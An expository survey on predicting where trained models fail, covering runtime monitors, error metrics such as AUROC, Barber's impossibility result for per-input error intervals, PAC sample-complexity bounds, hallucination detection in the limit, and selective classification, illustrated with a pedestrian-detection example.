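# Can the Inputs on Which a Model Fails Be Learned with Statistical Guarantees?

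## What it means to learn where a model fails

Failure prediction is the attempt to identify in advance which inputs a trained model will get wrong. The usual method is to train a second model on a record of the first one's successes and failures. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, that engineers cannot try every scenario before release, so they have to keep monitoring a system once it is in use. The correct answers are often unavailable by then, so engineers cannot count errors as they happen and have to predict them instead. The harder question is whether such a prediction can carry a statistical guarantee, meaning a proven bound on how often it is wrong.

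A car's camera system might classify patches of an image as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". It does well in most light but starts to miss people when low sun shines into the lens. This classifier is the base model, the model whose failures engineers want to predict. They run it on images whose correct classification they know and give each image a failure label of 1 if the base model was wrong and 0 if it was right. They then train a second classifier, the failure predictor, on the images and their failure labels. The failure predictor usually returns a score, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as a prediction of failure.

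The example has a real counterpart. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla cars were using the company's camera-based driver-assistance system in conditions such as glare. The cars had software meant to detect when the cameras' view had become poor. In the crashes that the regulator reviewed, this software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave an alert only immediately before the impact.

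The definition of a failure is partly a choice. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car matters more than missing one in a distant crowd. A failure predictor trained on one definition learns a different region of inputs from a predictor trained on another.

### The error probability and the failure region

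Write x for an input, f for the base model and Y for the correct label. Sammut (2025), in *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees*, describes the implicit target of failure prediction as the error probability function:

η(x) = P(Y ≠ f(X) | X = x)

In words, η(x) is the probability that the base model is wrong when the input is x.

In some settings, the input fully determines whether the model fails. Suppose a simulator draws a street scene from two numbers, the height of the sun and the distance to the pedestrian, and always draws the same scene from the same pair. For any given pair, the base model either finds the pedestrian every time or misses her every time, so the function η takes only the values 0 and 1. The failure region is the set of pairs at which the model fails. Even if nobody has found it, this region has a true boundary, which is a curve in the plane of the two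 numbers.

On a real road, the sun's angle and the pedestrian's distance do not fully determine whether the classifier fails, because clothing and posture also vary. With the sun at 10 degrees and the pedestrian 30 metres away, the classifier may miss three people out of ten. At that point η is 0.3, and more data will not move it to 0 or 1. The failure region therefore has to be defined by a threshold τ, as the set of inputs on which η exceeds τ. The point lies inside the region if τ is 0.2 but outside it if τ is 0.5, and neither answer is more correct. Comparing the harm of missed failures with that of needless alarms can help in choosing τ. If a missed failure does nine times the harm of a needless alarm, raising an alarm does less expected harm than staying silent wherever η exceeds 0.1, because the expected harms are equal at that value (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1).

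Giving the predictor the full image removes much of this chance, though some remains where the right label is in doubt. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, explains why this doubt matters for what one should try to learn. If the probability of a label is near 0 or 1 for most inputs, a method with enough data can often name the label. If the labels are noisy, even someone who knew the whole distribution would often have to answer "either", so the probability is the better thing to estimate.

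A probability of failure can also express uncertainty about where a sharp boundary lies. *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* (2023) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error at every point, and predicts failure wherever the probability of failure is at least 1/2. This probability reflects the statistician's uncertainty, so more simulator runs near a point would push it towards 0 or 1, but they would not change the 0.3 in the road example.

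### Maps and monitors

Engineers can use a failure predictor offline as a failure map, which describes the whole failure region and helps them decide where the system may operate and what data to collect next. They can also run it alongside the base model as a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm, stops the system or hands control to a person.

A map of where a model fails has to be right across the region, including parts that the system rarely visits. If low sun over a wet road makes up one frame in 10,000, a monitor can be wrong on all of those frames and its average accuracy barely drops. But a map that leaves them out could mislead someone who relies on it in a city where the combination is common. For this reason *Part-X* (2021), a family of algorithms that search for inputs on which a system breaks its requirements, gives probabilistic bounds on the volume of input space that it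 misclassifies, since volume doesn't depend on how often a condition occurs. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) maps the safe inputs instead, looking for a subset within which the number of misclassifications stays under probabilistic control.

A monitor only has to be right on the inputs that arrive, but its error rates apply only to those inputs. A monitor tuned on a summer in Phoenix may do badly in an Oslo winter. It also has to raise the alarm early enough for something to be done. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on monitors for robots, defines a monitor as a score computed from everything the robot has seen and done so far. The detection time is the first moment the score exceeds the threshold, and it is infinite if the score never does. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, defines lead time as the interval between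 the alarm and the failure. A car at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres in half a second, so an alarm with half a second of lead time may be correct but too late to help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that engineers attach a required response, with a deadline, to every condition they monitor.

False alarms are also hard to count because the driver can react before a predicted crash would happen. If the driver brakes after an alarm and no crash follows, the alarm was not necessarily false, since the braking may have prevented the crash.

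Both uses apply to the operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system's learned components do not endanger its safety. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that predict, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave that domain. Regulators need both kinds of knowledge. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the US agency NHTSA asked Tesla which visibility conditions weaken its system and which ones the system cannot recognise, and the answer would be a map. NHTSA also asked for two intervals that describe a monitor: how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long after detection it alerts the driver.

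### Counting the errors of a failure predictor

Suppose a monitor watches the pedestrian classifier on 1,000 images, with these invented counts:

| | Base model fails | Base model is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base model's failure rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of failures that get no alarm, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successes that get an alarm, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that precede a failure, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Precision drops when failures become rarer, even if the miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

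Plain accuracy is a poor way to judge the monitor. The monitor is right on 890 images, or 89%, while one that never raised an alarm would be right on 90%. It is more useful to measure how the base model performs when it answers only where there is no alarm. Its acceptance rate is then 83%, and its error rate falls from 10% on all images to 2.4% on the accepted ones (20 of 830).

The monitor's figures all change with the threshold. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that watches software agents for signs of failure, such as repeating the same steps. At a strict threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of the failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The strict setting suits automatic resets, where a false alarm is disruptive, and the looser one suits alerts to a human operator.

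Researchers often prefer the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successes score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

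Since AUROC depends only on the ranking, an engineer cannot infer from a good value how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot-control models, set one monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation data. The monitor ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% when it ran. Sammut objects more generally that current scores perform well on measures such as AUROC but offer no guarantee on how closely they approximate η.

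### What a guarantee can cover

The most ambitious guarantee would hold for each input, for example that the probability of an error on a particular image lies between 0.25 and 0.35. Without assumptions about η, no method can give usefully narrow intervals for each input when inputs vary continuously. The least ambitious guarantee covers only the average error rate over all inputs, which can hide high error rates on some of them. If the classifier errs on 41% of low-sun images and on 1% of all others, and one image in ten has low sun, the average error rate is 5%. A guarantee of "at most 5%" is then true but greatly understates the risk to pedestrians at sunset.

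Guarantees for groups lie between these extremes. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) defines groups of street images by signals a computer can measure, such as a high share of bright pixels together with high contrast for glare. The choice of groups matters because errors concentrate in groups that nobody would list at first. The detectors examined in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) missed pedestrians seen from the side more often than those facing towards or away from the camera. Sammut treats the whole range as a matter of resolution, dividing the inputs into cells and estimating one error probability per cell. A single cell gives the overall error rate, and one cell per input gives η. Larger cells contain more data but give less information about any particular image.

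A guarantee can also hold separately for each class of outcome. For example, a bound on the miss rate applies only to the inputs on which the base model fails.

Guarantees also differ in how they account for the calibration set. This is a set of labelled examples, kept out of training, that engineers commonly use to set the threshold. A different calibration set would have given a different threshold, and so a different true miss rate. An average guarantee bounds the miss rate averaged over all possible calibration sets, while a high-probability guarantee bounds it for the actual predictor, except with a small, stated probability of drawing a calibration set for which the bound fails.

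A monitor that meets its target miss rate on average across calibration sets can miss considerably more failures when calibrated on one particular set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), a textbook on error bounds that work with any model, gives the exact distribution of the true error rate for a standard calibration method. With 99 recorded failures and a target miss rate of 10%, the true miss rate averages 10% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. For roughly one calibration set in six, the monitor would miss more than 13% of failures. To be 95% sure of staying below 10%, the engineer would have to choose a threshold that misses about 5% on average, which would cause more false alarms.

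High-probability guarantees also require stronger assumptions about the data. Examples are independent and identically distributed when they all come from the same distribution and none carries information about the others. They are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. For instance, clips drawn at random from a fixed archive without replacement are exchangeable, but each draw changes what is left for the next. Exchangeability is enough for an average guarantee but, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, not for a high-probability one, which relies on the observed distribution of calibration scores being close to the true one. Consecutive frames from an evening drive satisfy neither condition, because the light fades during the drive and so the order of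 the frames matters.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether failure predictors can meet these standards comes from different kinds of work. Mathematicians have proved which guarantees are possible and how many examples they require, including what changes when failures are rare or when a Lipschitz constraint limits how fast a function can vary. Calibration methods give bounds for existing predictors, provided that future inputs resemble the calibration set. Researchers using a simulator can sample a failure region as densely as their budget allows, but the resulting map describes only failures in the simulator. Benchmarks on image classifiers compare many scores on the same labelled data, usually by AUROC. Trials on vehicles and robots must also consider timing, and in work on language models it is also difficult to decide what counts as a wrong answer.

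## Why failure cannot be certified input by input

Suppose an engineer has a trained pedestrian classifier and 1,000 labelled images. For each new image x, she wants an interval that contains the error probability η(x) 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of images and failures. She can always meet this requirement by returning the whole range from 0 to 1. Barber proved that she can't do much better unless failures are nearly deterministic, however many images she adds. The proof covers any yes-or-no label, including whether the classifier is wrong.

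### Barber's theorem

Let α be the share of intervals that may miss, for example 0.1. An algorithm studies n labelled examples and then returns an interval Ĉ(X) for each new input X. The algorithm is valid if

P(η(X) ∈ Ĉ(X)) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution of inputs and failures.

Barber's requirement is lenient because the probability is an average over new inputs as well as calibration sets. Sammut, who restates the theorem for failure prediction, requires the interval to be right with probability 1 − α at each x separately. An algorithm that achieves this also meets Barber's requirement, so Barber's lower bound on the interval's width applies to it too.

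The theorem assumes that no single input has positive probability, which is natural when inputs vary continuously. The average width then has a lower bound that does not depend on n. If η has the same value t at every input, with t between 0 and 1/2, the bound is 1 − α/(2t) when α is less than t, and t/(2α) when α lies between t and 1/2. For 90% intervals this gives:

| Error probability at every input | Lower bound on average width |
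|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 |

When η is 0.5, no algorithm does better than one that ignores the data. Such an algorithm can return the whole range 90% of the time and an empty interval otherwise, which gives an average width of 0.9. When η is 0.05, the interval's average width is at least five times the number it is meant to estimate.

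The bound also falls to 0 if η equals 0 at some inputs and 1 at all others, as with deterministic failures in a simulator. Barber's theorem therefore doesn't rule out precise maps of such failures, only precise error probabilities where failure is partly random.

### Why more data does not help

Sammut's intuition is that, without assumptions about η, only calibration examples at exactly x give information about η(x), and if x has probability zero, there will never be any. Barber's proof makes this precise by constructing a second distribution that produces the same data as the real one.

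Suppose a base model fails with probability 0.3 on every real-world image, and let α be 0.1. We construct an invented world by drawing a very long list of M images from the real distribution and giving each one its own random error probability. An image gets the value 0 with probability 0.4, and otherwise gets a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, as in the real world. In the invented world, each image is drawn uniformly from this list, with replacement, and the base model fails on it with its assigned probability.

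The engineer sees only one outcome per image, so she cannot tell whether the model fails on that image with probability 0.3 or with an unknown probability that averages 0.3. She could notice a difference only if the same image came up twice. With n calibration images drawn from a list of M, the chance of that is at most about n²/M. For 1,000 images and a list of a billion, this bound is one in a thousand, and a longer list makes it smaller. Her algorithm therefore returns practically the same intervals in both cases.

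Those intervals must also be valid in the invented world, where they may miss the assigned number on at most 10% of images. The numbers are evenly drawn for 60% of the images, so even if every miss falls on one of these, the intervals miss at most a sixth of the evenly drawn numbers (0.1/0.6). An evenly drawn number that is independent of the interval lands inside it with probability equal to the interval's width. The average width for these images is therefore at least 5/6, or about 0.83, as in the table.

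The engineer can also imagine a list on which every assigned value is 0 or 1. In that invented world, the model either always fails or never fails on a given image, so the interval has to contain the actual outcome 90% of the time. Barber uses this argument to show that every valid interval for a probability must also be a valid prediction of the label. In the example, the true error probability is 0.3 for every image, yet the interval has to contain 1 for at least two-thirds of images and 0 for at least 86%.

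There are finitely many digital images, so some must have positive probability. This makes little practical difference, because the proof only requires the listed images to be distinct, and long lists of camera images almost never contain exact duplicates.

Barber also constructs a valid algorithm whose average interval width approaches the bound as n grows, provided that some regression method can learn η. A regression estimate can therefore converge to 0.3 at every image while the narrowest valid interval around it still has an average width of 0.83. The engineer's estimate is then correct, but she can't rule out the invented world, in which it would be wrong. She can get narrower intervals by certifying only the average error probability in each cell of inputs.

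The problem is worse if she records the loss from each failure and sets no upper limit on it. Barber points out that valid intervals for the expected loss must then have infinite average width, because an event too rare to appear among n examples could cause an arbitrarily large loss.

### Does it help to assume smoothness?

In the invented world, two nearly identical images can have completely different error probabilities. An engineer who assumes that this doesn't happen can learn about η(x) from images close to x. If η is Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change has a fixed limit, the average error of a nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where d is the number of input dimensions. Halving the error then takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about 4,000 times as much in ten. The engineer also has to choose the degree of smoothness beforehand.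 As Barber notes, Low showed in 1997 that a valid interval at a fixed input cannot become narrower just because the function turns out to be smoother than assumed.

Sammut objects more specifically that η usually has jumps even when nothing in the underlying data does. With two classes, 0 and 1, let p(x) be the probability that the correct class is 1. The base model's error probability η(x) is p(x) where it answers 0 and 1 − p(x) where it answers 1. η therefore jumps at the decision boundary, where the answer changes, unless p is 1/2 there. An optimal classifier would change its answer where p is 1/2, so η is continuous only if the base model already has the optimal boundary.

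Sammut illustrates this with a single measurement x, normally distributed around −1 in class 0 and around 1 in class 1. If both distributions have variance 1 and the classes are equally common, the probability of class 1 is p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and the optimal classifier switches from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The base model switches at x = 0.5 instead. Its error probability rises from 0.12 at x = −1 to 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.73 just below x = 0.5, then drops to 0.27 and keeps falling as x increases.

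Sammut goes too far in concluding that results for smooth functions don't apply to failure prediction. The jump in η lies on the base model's decision boundary, which the engineer can locate by running the model. Sammut's theorem also shows that η is as smooth as p away from this boundary. The engineer can therefore divide the calibration examples by the base model's answer and estimate η(x) only from neighbours that received the same answer as x.

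She still has to assume that p is smooth, and she can't confirm this from her data, since the invented world would have produced the same data. She can therefore get a guarantee for each input, but it depends on this assumption, which she has to justify from her knowledge of cameras and streets.

### Using a failure region to correct the model

With the threshold τ at 1/2, the failure region in Sammut's example is the interval from 0 to 0.5. The base model answers 0 there although class 1 is more likely. About 12% of inputs fall in this interval, and the model is wrong on 62% of them. Anyone who knows the region can reverse the model's answers inside it, which lowers the error rate there to 38% and the overall error rate from 18.8% to 15.9%, the lowest any classifier can reach from x alone.

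The same argument works for any problem with two classes. Wherever η exceeds 1/2, the opposite answer is wrong with a probability of less than 1/2, so anyone who can identify this region can improve the model by flipping its answers there. An optimal model therefore has no such region, and its remaining errors come from noise in the labels.

An optimal model can still have a failure region at a lower threshold. With τ at 0.3, the optimal classifier's failure region in the example runs from about −0.42 to 0.42, where the two classes overlap most. An alarm there could be useful for referring the decision to a person with more information, but reversing the classifier's answer would not improve it.

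*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to models that output probabilities, which imply a forecast of the model's own loss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that a pedestrian is present in each of a group of hazy images, and its loss is the squared difference between this probability and the truth (1 or 0). If 0.9 were correct, the average loss would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so this is the model's forecast. But if only 70% of the images contain a pedestrian, the average loss is 0.25. A second model trained to predict the loss can learn this and forecast it more accurately than the base model does. This also exposes a flaw that an engineer can fix, since lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the average loss to 0.21.

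Gollakota and colleagues prove that this always happens. They define a loss predictor's advantage as how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the base model's own forecast of its loss. An advantage of *a* implies that the base model violates multicalibration by at least *a*/2. Multicalibration means that predicted probabilities are right on average within each of many groups of inputs as well as overall. In the other direction, a violation of size *b* makes an advantage of at least *b*² possible, if the measure of violation gives no weight to predictions of exactly 1/2. A model that always predicts 1/2 has a squared loss of 0.25 whatever the truth is, so it forecasts its own loss perfectly even though its predictions are useless. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier? (2025)* restates the equivalence for the right-or-wrong errors of a fixed classifier.

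On the hazy images, the correction changes the model's confidence but not its answer. "Pedestrian" is still the better guess, although it is wrong 30% of the time. The failure predictor is still useful if the car is designed to slow down whenever the error probability exceeds 0.2, because the uncorrected model would have estimated that probability at 0.1.

The experimental results are consistent with the theory. Gollakota and colleagues trained several kinds of base model on two tabular datasets, one on credit defaults and one on bank marketing, and four kinds of loss predictor for each. The loss predictors did better the more miscalibrated the base model was. The logistic regressions, random forests and small neural networks were all well calibrated, and for them the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. These are small problems by current standards, but the results suggest that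 a failure predictor with the same inputs as a well-trained base model may add little.

A failure predictor is more likely to work if it has information that the base model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere. The hospital also has each patient's medical history, and a predictor that uses it may identify cases where the model is likely to be wrong. The same information could also improve the diagnosis.

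### More than two classes

With more than two classes, knowing that an answer is probably wrong is not enough to identify the right one. Suppose a blurred shape is a pedestrian with probability 0.4, a cyclist with probability 0.3 and a road sign with probability 0.3. The best answer is "pedestrian", and it is wrong 60% of the time, so even an optimal model has a failure region at τ = 1/2. No other answer is more likely to be right, though the system can abstain on such an input or slow the car down.

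Reversing answers has a weaker counterpart when there are K classes. Someone who knows only η(x) could replace the model's answer with a random choice among the other K − 1 classes. The replacement is right with probability η(x)/(K − 1), which beats the original answer only if η(x) is greater than 1 − 1/K. This threshold is 0.5 for two classes, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand. At lower error probabilities, a failure predictor is enough for abstaining, but correcting the model requires a better classifier. A useful failure predictor for a model with many classes is therefore not by itself evidence that the model could do better with the same inputs.

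### Learning from correct examples alone

All these results assume a calibration set that contains failures as well as successes. For language models, correct text is plentiful, but someone has to find and label the errors. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector could learn from correct statements alone. They use a model of learning that Gold introduced in the 1960s and Angluin later developed.

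In this model, a "language" is a set of statements, and each language in a countable collection contains the statements that are true in one possible world. An adversary secretly picks one of these languages, K, as the truth and lists its members one by one, in any order, so that each eventually appears. The detector can check whether a statement belongs to any given language in the collection or to G, the set of statements that the language model produces. After each new example, the detector guesses whether the language model hallucinates, meaning that G contains something outside K. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are correct from some point onwards.

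Karbasi and colleagues illustrate this with whole numbers. Language 1 contains the multiples of 1, language 2 the multiples of 2, and so on. If K is the set of even numbers, a model that produces the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, since 3 is not even.

They prove that a collection allows detection in the limit exactly when it allows identification in the limit, which means eventually settling on K itself. A detector that has identified K can check the model's outputs against it one at a time. Conversely, suppose a working detector exists. Correct examples eventually rule out every language that lacks some member of K, but they never rule out a language that contains all of K and more. The learner can therefore run the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a language model's output. The detector eventually rejects every candidate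 that goes beyond K, so the first candidate on the list that fits the examples and passes the detector is then K.

Angluin had already worked out which collections allow identification. Each language L in the collection must have a finite "tell-tale" set of members such that no other language in the collection contains this set and is itself contained in L. Many simple collections fail this condition. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit (2026)* gives the example of the collection of all regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

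Karbasi and colleagues are mistaken in remarking that the multiples also fail. The number i alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, because any language of multiples that contains i contains all multiples of i. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) gives a method that works, which tracks the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. After 12 and 8 the divisor is 4, and after 6 it is 2. If K is the set of even numbers, the divisor then stays at 2, and the detector can reject a model that produces 3.

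Kleinberg and Wei also describe a collection for which identification is impossible. It contains the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each number i, the set of all numbers except i. Suppose that the language model produces every number, so that it hallucinates only if K lacks a number. The adversary lists numbers until the detector guesses "no hallucination", which it must eventually do because K might contain every number. The adversary then holds back one number that has not yet appeared and lists others until the detector changes its guess, which it must do because K might lack that number. Then the adversary reveals the number and repeats the process with another. Every number eventually appears, so the model never hallucinated, yet the detector changes its guess infinitely often because it can't tell from correct examples alone whether a statement is false or is true but has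 not appeared yet.

Labelled errors remove this difficulty. Karbasi and colleagues change the game so that the adversary lists every possible statement and correctly labels it true or false. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the model produces. Any false statement the model produces will eventually appear with its label, so the method works for every countable collection.

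However, the detector succeeds by looking statements up, and never has to predict whether an unlabelled statement is false. This works because the statements form a countable list and each one eventually appears. In Barber's setting, the new input is never among the labelled examples, so looking it up is impossible.

Results in the limit also provide little information about finite samples. The number of examples the detector needs depends on K, G and the order of the list, and the theorem gives no upper bound on it. If the detector has found no error after a million examples, it can't distinguish a faultless model from one for which the relevant example has not yet appeared. The detector also gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so a model with one false statement among billions counts as hallucinating.

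Later work in the same framework partly addresses rates and random samples. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies algorithms that may keep making errors forever, and bounds the long-run share of steps at which they err. Its results concern generating statements rather than detecting false ones, and a bound on the long-run share does not limit errors among the first million outputs. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) considers examples drawn at random from a distribution over the target language, and defines statistical rates for identifying that language. For detection, Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors are enough and whether their result still holds if some labels are wrong.

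## How many examples a failure classifier needs

Barber's theorem rules out narrow intervals for the error probability at each input. An engineer can still aim for a weaker goal, a yes-or-no failure predictor that is right on most new images. Once she has fixed the set of classifiers to choose from, she can use learning theory to work out how many labelled examples she needs, whatever the distribution of images.

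### The standard bounds

Learning theorists call such a set a class and measure its richness by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a group of inputs if its members can produce every possible assignment of labels to them. The VC dimension, written d, is the size of the largest group that the class shatters. Suppose each member of a class predicts failure whenever the sun is below some cutoff angle. A single image can receive either label, depending on the cutoff. But with one image at 5 degrees and another at 20, no cutoff gives "failure" at 20 and "success" at 5, so d = 1. The class of straight lines that divide a plane in two has d = 3.

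The usual aim is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The engineer wants an error rate of at most ε, except with a probability δ of drawing an unlucky set of examples. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives the optimal number of independent examples, up to a constant factor:

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε if some member of the class predicts every failure correctly
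- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² if no member does, where ε is now the amount by which the learned predictor's error rate may exceed that of the best member

With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, these come to about 1,300 and 130,000. The first number is smaller because a single mistake is enough to rule out a candidate when a perfect one exists. Without a perfect one, the engineer has to distinguish a candidate that errs on 20% of images from one that errs on 21%, and the sampling noise in that comparison shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples.

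A nearly perfect member helps almost as much as a perfect one. If the best member has error rate L\*, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, prove that n examples suffice for an excess error of order

√(L\*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n

and that no learner can do better in general. With L\* = 0.02, the 130,000 examples fall to about 4,850. These are also worst cases, which everyday problems rarely resemble, as the survey *Noise in Classification* (2020) points out.

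Even when failures are deterministic, as in a simulator, the number of examples needed may grow faster than 1/ε. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study labels that the input fully determines but that no member of the class reproduces. The number still grows with 1/ε² if members can differ from one another on infinitely many inputs, as two cutoff angles do. If any two members differ on at most K inputs, a learner can memorise the labels it has seen to reduce the number needed to 1/ε multiplied by a factor that rises with the cube root of K.

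In all these results, ε is an average over new inputs from the same distribution as the examples, and it counts missed failures and false alarms equally. A predictor that never raises an alarm therefore meets any ε above the failure rate. The average can also be low even when some errors are severe. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes three networks whose average prediction error was at most 3% of the permitted level, but whose worst errors on specially constructed cases were about twelve times the level permitted for those cases.

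### Why failures are as hard to learn as the task

Suppose the base model answers an input x with f(x), which is either 0 or 1, and the correct answer is c(x). The failure label is the exclusive-or f(x) ⊕ c(x), which is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. If the engineer knows only that c belongs to some class H, the failure function belongs to the class H_f = {h ⊕ f : h ∈ H}. Ben-David (2015) observes in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* that H and H_f have the same VC dimension.

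The proof is short. On any k inputs, f produces one fixed string of k answers. Taking the exclusive-or with this string flips the labels where f answers 1 and leaves the others alone. With two images on which f answers 1 and 0, the possibilities are:

| Correct labels | Answers of f | Failure labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

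Different strings remain different after the flip, and a second flip restores the originals, so H and H_f produce equally many label strings on the k inputs. One class therefore produces all 2^k strings exactly when the other does. This means the two classes shatter the same groups of inputs and have the same VC dimension.

The equivalence also holds for individual predictors. If a failure predictor g is wrong on 1% of images, then f ⊕ g gives the wrong answer to the original task on the same 1%. If a given model's failures could be learned from fewer examples than the task requires, the task could be too, which the lower bounds rule out. The difficulty remains even when the base model is accurate. If f errs on 1% of images, a predictor that always answers "no failure" also errs on 1%, but halving that rate can still take on the order of d/ε examples.

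The argument requires f to be fixed before the engineer draws her examples. If she wants one class that covers the failures of every base model in H, she needs all the functions h ⊕ h′ with h and h′ in H. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) restates a standard result that the VC dimension of this larger class is at most ten times that of H. With more than two labels, someone who has learned the task can still work out where the model fails, but knowing where it fails no longer determines the correct labels.

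### When failures are easier to learn

The equivalence applies to an engineer who starts from scratch. She needs fewer examples if she knows that the failures follow a simpler pattern than the task. Recognising pedestrians may need a very rich class, but if the classifier fails only when the sun is below some angle, a class with d = 1 is enough to predict the failures. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 400 examples.

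Simple failure patterns do occur. In another three networks, *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* traced 433 of 473 misread categories to a band around the cutoffs between categories, and the remaining 40 lay just below it. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (2023) searches for clusters of misclassified inputs, which it treats as signs of systematic error, rather than for single mistakes. But for the bound to apply, the engineer has to choose the simple class before she looks at the examples. If she chooses it to match a pattern she noticed in them, she needs fresh data.

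She may also have more data than the base model's developers had, such as a year of recordings from a fleet of cars. By the exclusive-or argument, she could use the same recordings to improve the model itself. A separate failure predictor makes more sense when she can't change the model, perhaps because a supplier owns it or a regulator has approved it in its current form.

Access to the model's internals also helps because its confidence scores and internal features reflect what it learned from its training data, so a predictor that uses them doesn't have to learn this again. The simplest such predictor raises an alarm whenever confidence falls below a threshold. The class of these threshold predictors has d = 1, so it can be learned from few examples, but its best member is only as good as the ranking of inputs by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*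 finds that rescaling the scores hardly changes this ranking, because a rescaling that preserves order leaves the same inputs at the bottom. Scores that use richer internal features or combine several models did improve the ranking.

### Answering only where all fitting hypotheses agree

A PAC bound allows some errors and doesn't identify the inputs where they occur. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) ask whether a classifier could avoid errors altogether by abstaining on some inputs. Their method keeps every hypothesis in the class that fits all the examples, answers where these hypotheses agree, and abstains elsewhere. If the class contains the true function and the labels have no noise, the true function is among the remaining hypotheses, so every answer is correct.

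In the example of the cutoff on the sun's angle, suppose the angles in 1,000 images are spread evenly between 0 and 60 degrees. The classifier failed on every image up to 9.95 degrees and succeeded on every image from 10.07 degrees up. Any cutoff between these two angles fits the data, so the method abstains between them. It predicts failure up to 9.95 degrees and success from 10.07 degrees up. An engineer who treats abstention as an alarm will never miss a failure.

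The gap lies between the nearest examples on either side of the true cutoff. Averaged over possible sets of n examples, each side of the gap contains about 1/n of all inputs, so the whole gap contains about 2/n, or 0.2% here. For 95% of sets, it contains less than about 4.7/n. These figures hold for any continuous distribution of angles, because they are shares of inputs, not widths in degrees.

No other method that guarantees zero error can answer more inputs. If a method answers an input on which two hypotheses that fit the data disagree, its answer contradicts at least one of them. That hypothesis could be the true one, so the method cannot guarantee zero error.

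In larger classes, the method may have to abstain more often to keep this certainty. For a finite class with N hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that it abstains on at most (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n of inputs, with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 7%. An ordinary learner that picks any hypothesis fitting the examples and answers every input has an error rate of at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n, or 0.1%. The abstention bound grows linearly with N, while the error bound grows only logarithmically. For some classes, the abstention bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

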